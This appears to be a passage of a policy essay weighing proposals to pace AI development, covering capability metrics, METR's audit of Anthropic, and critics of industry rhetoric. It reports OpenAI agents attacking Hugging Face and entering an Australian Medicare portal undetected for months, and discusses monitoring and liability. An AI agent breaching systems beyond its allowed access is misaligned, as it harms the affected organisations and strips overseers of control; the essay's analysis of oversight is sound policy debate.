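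A company could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would spot this trick, but might struggle to tell a subtler one from an honest change in training methods.

Counting computing power instead is no easier. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would restrict only the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but it would also restrict safety research. Because every exemption gives companies a reason to relabel their work, Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capabilities research than too little.

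Kaplan's premises are modest, and the evidence supports his doubts about relying on loss alone. His argument is weakest where it moves from a good measure to a real limit, because measuring progress does not force anyone to stop. Larsen and colleagues observe that Pachocki did not say who would decide whether a company had complied. Anthropic has offered a partial answer. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

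METR's earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult this is. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that might speed up other developers. This is a respectable reason, especially for a company that wants AI to develop more slowly, but readers have to trust METR's judgement, and the company under examination decided what evidence they could see.

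### Rogue agents and salvation

Other critics think the discussion lets people off too lightly. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, calls superintelligence an "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that absorbs blame before it can reach a person. She argues that talk about what AI might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are doing now. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Houser thinks the company should have said "look at this weapon we made and the crime we did with it", and that it instead presented the agents as a mysterious creature it had discovered and needed more resources to control. She also doubts METR's independence because some of its staff share the industry's expectations about AI.

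Biilmann makes a similar complaint about language, although he favours AI development. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents behind the Hugging Face attack as secret AI civilisations. Biilmann asks why the headlines did not simply read that OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, given that large teams of people plan and pay for every training run.

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, is more concerned with promises of salvation. If people believe that AI will solve all of humanity's problems, she argues, building it as quickly as possible becomes a moral duty, and everyone else can only adapt. She cites SpaceX, which told investors in its June share offering that the industry was on the verge of such an AI. She describes a "cult of AI" whose members look forward to merging with machines, and says it ultimately aims to automate away human labour and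 autonomy and replace democracy with rule by a few very rich men.

Proponents have good answers to parts of this. Coxon's warning, the most widely read of the autumn, was about human decisions. He blamed competitive pressure and people who skip steps in overseeing AI. Investigators also have to describe what the software did, just as a crash report describes an engine failure without excusing the airline. And calling an agent autonomous need not reduce its owner's responsibility. In many countries, the keeper of a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes even if he was careful, because tigers are known to do things their keepers did not choose. Houser asks why OpenAI aimed its weapon and pulled the trigger, but that comparison is wrong if nobody there chose Hugging Face as a target. A better question is why the company ran the experiment with the controls it had.

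Maréchal's account fits some accelerationists better than others. Verdon expects people to merge with machines, and Mechanize's founders set out to automate all work, though they want taxes to support the people it displaces. Andreessen, by contrast, wants people to have jobs they are proud of. To show that the industry as a whole wants to end democracy, Maréchal would need evidence about many more people than its most outspoken billionaires. People with strange beliefs can also make correct predictions, so the beliefs alone are not evidence of how capable AI will become. But she is right that "we can only adapt" conceals a choice. The laboratories that supported pacing in August accepted this, because pacing AI development requires people to have control over it.

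### Who would answer for the Medicare breach?

Each position would lead to a different response to a single incident, such as the one in Australia.

| Position | Who explains | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care makes AI development faster | OpenAI's researchers | The company itself | It fixes the fault before building further |
| Liability sets the pace | OpenAI | A court | Damages, and slower launches if these are large |
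| No pause | OpenAI, where existing law requires it | Existing courts and regulators | Any penalty the law provides, while training continues |
| Limits based on measurements | OpenAI and outside evaluators | Whoever decides whether monitoring is good enough | More capable models wait until monitoring improves |
| Human decisions come first | The people who approved the training run | Courts and legislators | Consequences for those people and the company |

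Rao's slogan does not require an outside judge, so by itself it would leave Australians relying on OpenAI's interest in avoiding delays. Lazzarin's opposition to a pause could go with strict punishment or none, depending on each country's law. Houser and Maréchal would focus on particular people, but a court would struggle to assign responsibility if dozens of researchers and managers had each approved a small part of the experiment.

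Biilmann's approach would give Australia the clearest right to an explanation. But the breach did little direct damage, so a court might award too little to slow OpenAI down. Damages would not account for the harm the breach showed to be possible, which is the main reason it mattered. Limits like those Pachocki and Kaplan discuss would handle this better. Under them, a company that cannot keep its agents out of a government's health records would have to wait before building something more capable, even if nobody was hurt, because it has not learned to monitor them.

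Such a limit works only if the people enforcing it learn of the failure. When the agent entered the portal in June, that report would have had to come from OpenAI, because the Australian government did not find out about the breach until September.
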